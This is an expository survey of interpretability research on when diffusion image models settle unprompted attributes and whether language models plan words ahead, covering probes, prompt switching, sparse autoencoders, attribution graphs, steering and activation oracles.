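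Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the person's gender must come from the starting noise, because the prompt has no token for gender that cross-attention could use. The noise might make a certain hairstyle more likely in one part of the image and lipstick more likely in another. Self-attention would then spread and reinforce these cues until they form one consistent person. This is a hypothesis, and they did not trace individual cues from the noise to the finished picture.

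The noise can explain why one picture shows a woman and the next a man, but not why a model draws men far more often. The noise comes from the same distribution whatever the prompt, so the skew must come from training. Part of it may enter through cross-attention, since the encoding of a word like "doctor" can carry an association with men. When the prompt doesn't specify gender, the choice is therefore partly a default learned in training and partly random.

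### Requested and unrequested versions of the same attribute

Zaleska and colleagues tested whether a model's activations differ when the prompt asks for an attribute, such as youth, and when the model adds it unprompted. They trained a probe to distinguish the activations for pictures from "a photo of a person" that happened to show an attribute from those for pictures whose prompt named it. Accuracy on new pictures ranged from 56.8% for "a sad person" to 88.9% for "a younger person", compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62.1% for "a man" and 70.5% for "a woman". They conclude that the model uses distinct mechanisms for requests and for implicit choices.

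A simpler explanation is that the probe detects the difference between the prompts. "A photo of a younger person" contains a word that "a photo of a person" lacks, and the encoding of that word enters the network at every cross-attention layer. The probe could detect this trace even if the model made people young in the same way in both cases. The pictures may differ too, for example if people look happier when the prompt mentions happiness. One control, which Zaleska and colleagues do not report, would be to compare two neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a person" and "a picture of a person", using only pictures with the same outcome. If a probe separated these as well as it separated the original pair, the original result would be weak evidence about mechanisms.

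They also trained one set of gender probes on general prompts and another on prompts that named a gender, then used each set to steer images from prompts that left gender open. The remaining gender imbalance was nearly the same, at 0.089 and 0.087 respectively. A direction learned from prompts that name a gender therefore also controls gender when the prompt leaves it open. The model may well have a single representation of gender that either a word in the prompt or the noise can activate.

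An investigator could find the representation of a woman in an image model without learning whether the prompt or the noise activated it. If the prompt is available, reading it is easier.

### Switching the prompt midway

Prompt switching requires no probe. The investigator starts with one prompt, replaces it partway through and checks whether the new content still appears. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, started with prompts such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person". They repeated this with the switch at every denoising step and with 100 seeds, and a vision-language model answered whether each finished picture showed the concept. The score, concept insertion success, is the share of seeds for which it did:

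CIS(τ) = (1/N) Σ yᵢ(τ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the picture from seed i shows the concept and 0 if not. The switch happens at time τ, which runs backwards from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). The crossing time τ₅₀ is the smallest τ at which the score is at least 50%, so it is the last moment when a switch works at least half the time. A large τ₅₀ means the model settles the attribute early.

In an invented example, the prompt for the woman at the bus stop switches to one that gives her a red scarf. The scarf appears for 72 of 100 seeds if the switch comes at τ = 0.6, for 55 at 0.5 and for 31 at 0.4. If these are the only moments tested, τ₅₀ is 0.5 and τ₇₀ is 0.6. The small gap between them means that a slight delay in switching makes the scarf appear much less often.

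Sammani and colleagues tested about 800 concept descriptions on five models. Style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to enter early. Age and gender generally became fixed around the middle, and accessories in the middle or later. For accessories, τ₅₀ was 0.41 in SDXL, 0.46 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which use a newer training method called rectified flow, generally fixed attributes earlier and more abruptly than the other three models. The step at which one model fixes a detail such as a scarf therefore doesn't reliably predict when another model will fix it.

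How late a detail can be added also depends on the surroundings. A baby could be added later to a picture of a playground than to one of a bus stop, and the reverse was true for a teenager. The switch to scrubs could come later in a hospital than on a street. In general, unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, needed an earlier switch than common ones, such as a cat in a living room. This makes sense if the model's defaults for a setting already lean towards its usual contents. A late crossing time can therefore reflect how ordinary a detail is for its setting.

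Several checks support the measurements. Four vision-language models gave similar curves for animals, and rewording the base prompt hardly changed the order in which concepts became fixed. But the method measures only how long a request can still take effect. Sammani and colleagues discarded seeds that already produced the concept under the base prompt, and for some concepts they also pushed generation away from it before the switch. The results therefore describe adding a scarf to pictures that would not have had one. A scarf that appears without a request might become fixed at a different time.

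The step at which a detail is settled depends on whether the prompt switch is meant to add or remove it. When Sammani and colleagues started with the concept in the prompt and then switched to the neutral version, removal began to fail much earlier in the process than insertion did. For a while, then, a switch can still add a scarf but can no longer remove one.

An early switch also changes more than the intended detail. It may add a scarf to the woman but also make her look like a different person. In the paper's image-editing tests, similarity to the original picture was 0.934 when the switch came so late that the concept appeared only 30% of the time, and 0.768 when it came early enough that the concept appeared 90% of the time.

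### Sparse autoencoders and the order of settling

Prompt switching shows when a request no longer affects the image, and sparse autoencoders can show what the network represents at that point. In the apple-in-a-basket study, Tinaz and colleagues labelled each autoencoder feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active, then used the labels to predict the area each noun in a prompt would occupy. At the first denoising step, the predicted and actual areas overlapped by about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions had nearly stopped improving by the middle of the process, which suggests that the layout was mostly final.

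An overlap of 0.26 is modest. For comparison, marking the whole image every time scored about 0.20 in the earlier test of attention maps, which used other pictures. The interventions are better evidence that the layout is partly in place at the start but can still change, because they could move objects early on but not midway. In one midway attempt, strengthening the book feature in the top-left quarter turned a teacup there into a book, but the large book filling most of the scene stayed in place.

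Tinaz and colleagues had to intervene strongly to change the layout even in the early stage. They suspect that shortcuts in the network, and the separate prediction from an empty prompt, carried information around the layer they altered, so their failure to change the layout midway does not prove that it was already final.

Their results for style seem to contradict those from prompt switching. Strengthening a "cartoon" feature early in the process rearranged the picture without making it look like a cartoon, while strengthening it in the middle did produce the style. Sammani and colleagues, however, found that a request for a style had to arrive early. Both results can be correct because the interventions differ. A feature change made in the early stage ends with that stage, but a new prompt affects every remaining step. An early style request is therefore still active in the middle, when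 the feature change worked. This is a reason to name the intervention when saying that a model settled something "early".

The order may not depend on having many steps. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) examines SDXL Turbo, which can produce a picture in a single step. It reports that composition still comes before material and style, but across the layers of the network instead of across steps.

A feature is hard to follow from one denoising step to the next when each step has its own autoencoder, as in the work of Tinaz and colleagues, because the scarf feature at one step may not match any single feature at another. Later designs use a shared set of features. *TIDE* (2025) accounts for the denoising step when it analyses activations from a transformer-based image model, and *SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single set for several parts of the network and all steps.

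Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, address another problem. Most of what is present at one step is left over from the step before, so a feature's presence doesn't reveal when it arrived. They predict the activations aᵢ at each recorded step from those at the previous one and keep only the remainder:

rᵢ = aᵢ − ( Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ )

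The matrix Wᵢ and the numbers bᵢ come from fitting a linear relationship to many generated pictures. A single autoencoder then learns features from the first activations and all the remainders together. If a scarf first appears at the third recorded step and then stays, it should show up mainly in the remainder r for that step.

The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by switching the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. It estimated the step from when the five features that changed most usually act. It identified the correct step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Without the subtraction, the same procedure scored 25% because it assigned nearly every change to the start. When the new prompt was used from the beginning, the full method placed the change at the earliest possible point in 260 of 290 cases.

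The method could help find when a model makes an implicit choice, but the evidence so far concerns changes caused by a new request. The method also compares two runs, and runs from two seeds that differ in the scarf will usually differ in much else. The investigator would need a pair of runs that differ in little besides the scarf. Yeung and colleagues add that it is still unclear what the features mean and what causal role they play.

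### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) built a system that accepts any written question, such as "What is the person wearing?", and answers it from a diffusion model's activations. They call it the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), after similar tools for language models.

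DAO reads activations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which divides the image into 1,024 patches. A small convolutional network compresses the activations for these patches into 64 vectors, each the size of a token vector in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. These vectors replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question, and Llama writes an answer. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the convolutional network together with small additions to Llama, using about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 generated pictures. They trained a separate DAO for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28.

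Some questions are about content the prompt specifies, such as what the person is repairing in "A person repairs a bicycle beside an apartment stairwell". Others are about details the prompt leaves open, such as the colour of the letter in an image generated from "capital letter a", which was dark green.

The evaluation used 3,000 questions of each kind on 1,000 new pictures, and a language model judged the answers. At step 6, the results were:

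| What answers the question | Prompted content | Unprompted content |
|---|---|---|
| DAO without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| DAO with activations from the wrong picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Vision-language model viewing the unfinished picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| DAO | 55.3% | 66.6% |

DAO also beat all three baselines at steps 13 and 21. Its accuracy on prompted content stayed roughly level over the three steps, while its accuracy on unprompted content tended to rise. This pattern is expected if the prompt is available throughout and the implicit choices accumulate.

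At step 6, DAO scored higher on unprompted content than on prompted content, but it could answer 35.9% of the unprompted questions without any activations, so many answers were guessable. The activations added 31 percentage points for unprompted content and 43 for prompted content, so the higher score does not mean that implicit choices are easier to read. The comparison with the vision-language model also needs some caution, because DAO was trained extensively on activations from half-finished pictures, while the vision-language model was general-purpose.

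A correct answer at step 6 may also reflect Stable Diffusion's default rather than something specific to the picture. If Stable Diffusion nearly always drew the letter in dark green, DAO could infer the prompt from the activations and give the usual colour without reading the colour of this particular letter. In tests by Yamamoto and colleagues, DAO did better on unprompted content than language models that received the prompt, but those models had not been trained on half a million Stable Diffusion pictures and would not have learned its defaults. A stricter test would generate many pictures from one prompt, using different seeds, and check whether DAO's answers follow the differences between them.

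Accuracy for layout, lighting, viewpoint and the presence of objects improved little after step 6, which suggests that the model settles much of this early. Accuracy for texture, exact object type, clothing, hair and colour improved much more. The colour result is hard to reconcile with the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues, who found that colour was settled early. The difference may arise because they tested a table colour requested in the prompt, while the DAO questions covered unrequested colours of many kinds of things. The information may also have been present at step 6 but DAO failed to detect it, a possibility Yamamoto and colleagues raise about low scores in general.

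### Swapping components

Yamamoto and colleagues also used DAO to find the parts of the network that influence an attribute. They generated each pair of pictures from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door. They calculated how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the difference between DAO's two outputs at step 6. The components included individual attention heads and the layers between them.

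To check the ranking, they generated the first picture again but replaced the outputs of the top-ranked components with those from the second. A swap succeeded if the new picture showed the second value, such as a blue door. Over five attributes, with 16 pairs each, the success rates were:

| Components swapped | Ranked by DAO | Ranked by vision-language model | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 33% | 7.5% |
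| 8 | 65% | 39% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 81% | 59% | 8.7% |
| 32 | 86% | 60% | 12.5% |

A few components out of more than a thousand can therefore change an attribute, and DAO is good enough to find them. But both door colours were in the prompts, so the experiment does not show which components determine the colour when the prompt mentions only a door.

In a follow-up that comes closer to that question, Yamamoto and colleagues used prompts that left the attribute open and trained a small adjustment to only eight components. The adjustment produced the intended value in 34% of pictures with the top components for that attribute, 17% with the top components for a different attribute and 8% with random ones. The components that carry a request can therefore also change an attribute the prompt doesn't mention, much as the gender directions did. The success rate is modest, so other components may well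 play a part, and the experiment does not show what determines the attribute without the adjustment, such as why a door was red before the adjustment turned it blue.

The division between self-attention and cross-attention may also not hold in newer models such as this one, where text and image tokens share attention layers. An October 2026 study by Dahary and colleagues, cited by Yamamoto and colleagues, found that the text tokens contain substantial information about the final picture even at early steps. A visual detail read from a text token may therefore have come from the image, so finding it there is not good evidence that the prompt asked for it.

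### When early commitment is amplified noise

Even if an image model represents an attribute early and an experimenter can steer it, the attribute may not be part of a plan, because amplified noise would pass the same tests. Suppose the model starts with a 0.51 probability of giving the woman a scarf, the same as the probability of heads for the coin in the first section. The log-odds of the scarf are then log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. If every denoising step doubled them, they would reach 0.04 × 2⁷ = 5.12 after seven steps, a probability of 99.4%.

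These numbers are invented, but the process would look much like a decision. A probe would predict the scarf with growing confidence, and a small push at the start could remove it, while the same push after seven steps would do almost nothing. Prompt switching would reveal a point after which the scarf was hard to remove. Yet the scarf would be there only because the noise happened to favor it. All the methods described here can show when a model settles on a detail, but the timing alone can't establish that the detail served a purpose.

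Rerunning a prompt with new seeds can help show whether a detail comes from chance or from a default of the model. If a detail is settled early, that isn't evidence against either explanation. A model could represent a default from the first step because the outcome is almost certain.

As with the key and the flowerpot, evidence for a plan would have to come from what else changes when one detail is removed. Suppose a woman at a bus stop is looking down at a dog. An investigator could keep the prompt and the noise fixed and suppress the dog feature in the first few steps. If the woman then faced the road, her gaze had depended on the dog. If she still looked down at the empty pavement, the gaze and the dog were probably separate. To check the first result, the investigator would need to repeat the test with other early features, since almost any early change can disturb a whole picture.

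The studies above were not designed to find such dependencies. They count an intervention as successful when it changes only the target attribute, and they treat other changes mostly as damage. Some of those other changes would be evidence of a plan, because they could include details that were there to support the one removed.

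## Testing whether a word was planned or improvised

The image experiments rarely tested whether a model arranges other details around one it has already settled. Researchers have tested this directly in language models, mostly with rhyming couplets. The second line of a couplet must end in a particular sound and also make sense. A model could produce the same line by representing the last word early and building towards it, or by writing word by word and looking for a rhyme at the end.

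Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined one couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and took the most probable token at each step. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for sound and meaning jointly favouring "rabbit" only when the model reached the last word.

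### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues found these features with an attribution graph, a map of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output token. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. The companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes building a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for a component that is easier to interpret than single neurons.

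That component is a transcoder. It is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the version for a single layer:

z = f( W_enc h + b_enc )

MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the input to the MLP, and z lists how active each feature is, with most entries at zero. The function f is fixed, and training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and was more elaborate, because a feature at one layer could also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

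A transcoder never matches the MLPs exactly. For the prompt under study, the researchers add the missing part back as error nodes, which have no interpretation but show how much the features leave out. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is an edge of the graph. In the simplest case, the edge from feature s to feature t at the same token is

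edge(s → t) = z_s · ( d_s · e_t )

where d_s is the direction in which s writes and e_t is the direction that t reads. In an invented example, a feature for the sound "-it" has an activation of 2 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.3. It then adds 0.6 to the input of the "rabbit" feature. Between different tokens, the fixed attention adds further matrices to the product.

The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, keep only the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence. People then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. The researchers test that hypothesis by changing the same features in the original.

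### Rabbit or habit

In the graph for "rabbit", features at the word "it" activate features for rhyming sounds, and these activate features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features then promote "rabbit" at the end of the next line. Lindsey and colleagues also made a graph for the word "like", in which the same "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a".

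When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit". Without the rabbit, the comparison disappeared too, so "like" had been there to set up "rabbit". A similar result would show that a flowerpot was in a story for the sake of the key. In another test, they suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

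They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, the original "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with one injection and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with the other. Both new lines lead up to their last word, but a line about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green" hardly does, so the 70% measures control over the last word better than it measures planning of the whole line. One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the kind of animal as much as the word.

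Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, either the transcoder lacked the right features or the model had not planned ahead. Asking Haiku whether it planned a word would not settle the question, since in the same study it misdescribed how it adds two numbers. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, are another way to examine this couplet.

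Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026) that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. But in May 2025 the company released tools for making attribution graphs of models with public weights, and most later work uses such models.

### Four verdicts on a feature

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the rabbit result into a general test. Suppose a model is about to write one token, and another token, the target, appears later in its output. A feature counts as planning the target if it meets two conditions.

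Future-token encoding means that the feature's direction points towards the target token. To test for this, the investigator multiplies that direction by the matrix that converts activations into token scores, and checks whether the target has one of the highest scores (in the examples, one of the top ten).

Precursor influence means that the feature affects both the target and the words leading up to it. The investigator subtracts a multiple of the feature's direction at an early token and regenerates the rest of the text. To show precursor influence, the next token must change, at least one token between that token and the target must change, and the target must disappear.

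Nainani and colleagues label a feature "planning" if it meets both conditions, "improvisation" if it encodes the target but has an effect only immediately before the target appears, and "neither" if it encodes no future token. They reserve "can't say" for ambiguous cases, such as when the target is already in the prompt and the feature could simply reflect that, or when the subtraction turns the output into nonsense.

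They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. It has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature at every token is impractical. Their search runs as follows:

1. Find a set of features, each at a particular token, that recovers at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token when all others are off. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 candidates.
2. Keep those that encode a later token, and group the ones at the same layer and token that share a target. A group has about 50 members on average.
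3. Subtract each group as a whole and check for precursor influence.
4. For groups that pass, work backwards through the text to find the earliest point at which removing a feature still deletes the target.
5. Test the remaining features just before the target, to find the improvised cases.

Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. Nainani and colleagues inspected the features behind "habit" by hand and found one group for speech sounds and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

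The same small model did seem to plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. It had written `return sorted(marks` and continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the mark, the second element of each pair, because Python counts from zero. While the model was predicting the comma, a feature at the word "sorted" already pointed to "1" more strongly than to any other token. Subtracting that feature made the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma. Without the instruction to sort by mark, the program failed its tests.

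Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was going to write the 1. But suppressing the feature may have removed the 1 only because it turned the comma into a closing bracket, which left no place for a 1. One could check this by keeping the feature suppressed, putting the comma back by hand and letting the model continue. If it still wrote `x[1]`, the feature had influenced the comma without being needed for the 1.

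Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, with no clear rule separating the two groups. The other 36 received neither label. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for the correct token, "2", but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign produced the correct formula. A planned detail can therefore be a mistake, so an error in the output is not evidence that the model improvised.

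### An accountant

Precursor influence requires the words before the target to change, but not to suit the target. Hanna and Ameisen also require them to suit it. They define forward planning as a representation of a later word or concept causing the model to produce it, and backward planning as the same representation causing the model to write a context in which the word fits. Together, these two conditions match the definition of a planned detail. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may prevent "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the model has done no backward planning.

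English articles make a convenient test because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the following word. Hanna and Ameisen gave descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the middle sizes did progressively better, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

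In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is" and feed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero in cases each model got right, and "an" became less probable. In cases it got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more probable, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect on words that take "a", since "a" is the default and a model can get it right without representing the noun.

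One objection is that the "accountant" direction might promote "an" directly, because it happens to resemble the direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct effect remained. It was much weaker. Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word. They answer with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". A model is less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit. The smaller models could do the subtraction but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they weren't using the upcoming number to choose the verb.

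### 985 first lines

The article comes only one word before the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning further ahead. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had the five models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed in about 60% of cases, or 80% if only the vowels had to match.

The graphs for the larger models show that they look for a rhyme late. They write much of the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that respond to an approaching line ending make the models attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound they need to rhyme with.

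The sound at the end of a couplet's first line controls the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that sound and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The middle of the second line usually changed as well.

To test whether the new middle led up to the new rhyme, they cut the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from both, so the altered words had not prepared for it any better than the original ones.

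There were exceptions over short distances. In a minority of the larger models' couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active shortly before the word appeared. Strengthening such features in ordinary prose sometimes produced fitting phrases like "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

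### Steering and patching

Maar and colleagues reach a broader conclusion with a simpler method. To steer a couplet from rhymes on "sick" to rhymes on "pain", they average the activations at one token over many lines of each kind and add the difference at that token:

h′ = h + 1.5 · ( average for "pain" − average for "sick" )

The tests covered ten families of rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

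To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. A model can recover the rhyme more often than chance only if the remaining words suggest it, and all 23 models did so. When a model had been steered toward a new rhyme, the line it wrote led back to that rhyme nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. A shared topic could explain some of this, because a line about darkness may end in "night" even when nothing has to rhyme. It is less likely to explain the whole effect, because the steered lines followed the same first lines as the ordinary ones.

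Maar and colleagues found similar effects in short answers. Steering the models towards the answer "heart" and away from "eye" made them use "a" more and "an" less. On a harder task, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys remain if 4 of 7 are lost, and steered it towards the answer "1". It wrote "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When they put "is" in the text without steering, it never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone could not have caused the wrong number. The sorting example lacks this sort of check. The result was strong only for some prompts, though. Over the whole set, steering changed the answer from "3" to "1" in 9% of cases and never from "1" to "3".

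In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied where in the text a model keeps information about the rhyme, using 14 models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe predicted the rhyming word much better from activations at the line break than from those at the next token.

They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Copying in the line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 67% of completions by Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, it did so in 0% to 7% of completions. Most of those models depended on the last word of the first line throughout. Patching the activations at that word changed the rhyme in 76% of completions by Qwen3-32B and 75% by Llama-3.1-70B. Probes had therefore found the rhyme at a place where most of the models made little or no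 use of it.

In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer. The percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts with 20 completions each, but the gap between this model and the others is too large to be due to sampling error.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | What it looks for | Finding |
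|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A word that shapes the line before it | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A token whose removal changes earlier tokens | Couplet improvised; planning in 13 of 60 coding tasks |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | A word or rhyme that makes the context fit it | Reliable for articles at 14B; little in couplets |
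| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme or answer that shifts the words before it | Planning in all models, weaker in small ones |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Use of the rhyme stored at the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B |

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. In the other models, Maar and colleagues had to steer at the last word of the first line. That word is part of the prompt, so changing it would also affect a model that used it only when choosing the final rhyme. Steering there therefore can't show whether the model planned the rhyme in advance. The case for planning in those models rests on the regenerated last words and on the articles.

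Ma and Rui's criterion is strict about where the model stores the rhyme, but it does not require backward planning, in which the model chooses the earlier words of a line to lead up to the rhyme. They supplied the first few words of the second line themselves and counted only the final rhymes. Their result shows that Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme at the line break and uses it, but not that it plans backward.

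Differences between models can't fully explain the different results, because Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both tested Qwen-3 models. Their tests of the words before the rhyme also differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a slight bias towards the rhyme can show up in the regenerated words. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the context. They also tested whether the altered line did better than the original, which is harder than beating chance. A model with weak backward planning could pass the first test and fail the second.

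The choice between "a" and "an" raises a similar problem. Maar and colleagues look for a shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen count correct answers. If steering raised a small model's use of "an" from 5% to 15% (invented numbers), the model would show some planning by the first standard but fail the second.

The tests also differ in whether they look for a word or a sound. Nainani and colleagues require a feature that points to the exact token, so they could miss a plan to end on "-it" that doesn't yet include a particular word. Maar and colleagues found that sounds were much easier to steer than words. When they tried to make a line end specifically in "night" or "light", that word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for a particular word may emerge in larger models, which would fit the result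 for Haiku.

Much of the disagreement thus comes from differences in definition and method, but some real differences between models remain. The same patching procedure found that Gemma-3-27B used the line break and that Llama-3.1-70B, the larger model, did not. Ma and Rui leave the reason open. The clearest evidence of planned details so far comes from Haiku's choice of "rabbit" and the largest Qwen-3 model's choice of articles.

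### Plans that these tests can miss

A plan may be spread over many features. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and their rule for finding these features missed a fair number. In the question-answering experiments, the model produced the new noun much less often when one token was steered than when it was given a question written for that noun. Maar and colleagues suspect that the plan for an answer is spread across several tokens and layers. Removing one part of such a plan may therefore leave the output unchanged.

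Some plans also don't correspond to a single word. A story might build towards a betrayal without ever using that word, so future-token encoding would have no target token. Steering with averages could still work, because an experimenter can compare stories that end in betrayal with stories that end in reconciliation. But the difference would also include anything else that distinguishes the two sets, such as a darker tone from the start.

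The distances in these experiments are short, at most about a line of verse. In their test closest to a story, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue an opening sentence with one that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced the activations there, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the story switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change. The words before the animal were also generic. A "small, curious fox" could as easily have been a small, curious mouse, so nothing earlier in the sentence depended on the animal being a fox.

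Planning is harder to detect in longer stories because a model can turn an incidental detail into apparent foreshadowing by using it later. It might mention a flowerpot in the opening without planning to use it, then hide a key there 500 words later. To a reader, this looks the same as a plan, and none of these studies tests for planning at that distance.

Attribution graphs also leave out much of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method copies the attention patterns from the original run, it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to help explain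 this.

### Why "no plan found" is weaker evidence

A researcher can show that a model planned a word by finding one representation whose removal changes both the word and the text leading up to it. Showing that the model did not plan the word is harder, because the researcher would have to rule out every such representation, including any that the transcoder failed to learn.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that a model plans half of its rhymes, and that the test detects 50% of real plans and wrongly reports a plan for 5% of improvised rhymes. The probability of a plan after each result is then:

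Plan found: 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 91%

No plan found: 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

The positive result nearly settles whether the word was planned, while the negative one only lowers the probability of a plan from 50% to 34%. If the test detected 90% of plans, a negative result would lower that probability to about 10%.

Positive results depend on a low rate of false alarms, which is why the comparisons with random features matter. For negative results, the most useful check is whether the same method finds plans elsewhere in the same model. Nainani and colleagues found plans in the 13 coding tasks, so their failure to find one in Gemma-2-2B's couplet is more informative than it would be alone. Finding a plan in another of the model's poems would have made the negative result stronger still, since their autoencoders may represent code better than rhyme.

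## Translating a language model's activations into sentences

An investigator who trains a probe or suppresses a feature must first think of a possible reason for the detail. To find out that a story includes a flowerpot because of a key, the investigator has to think of the key. Often nobody knows what to look for. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and few people would have thought to train a probe for the model's guess about the user's native language.

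Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that guess by using another language model to translate activations into English. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The model had represented Russian in advance, but probably because of a habit it learned from this faulty data.

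### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers written questions about another model's activations, a task known as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four models, each starting from a copy of the model it would examine. Yamamoto and colleagues extend the idea with their image-model oracle.

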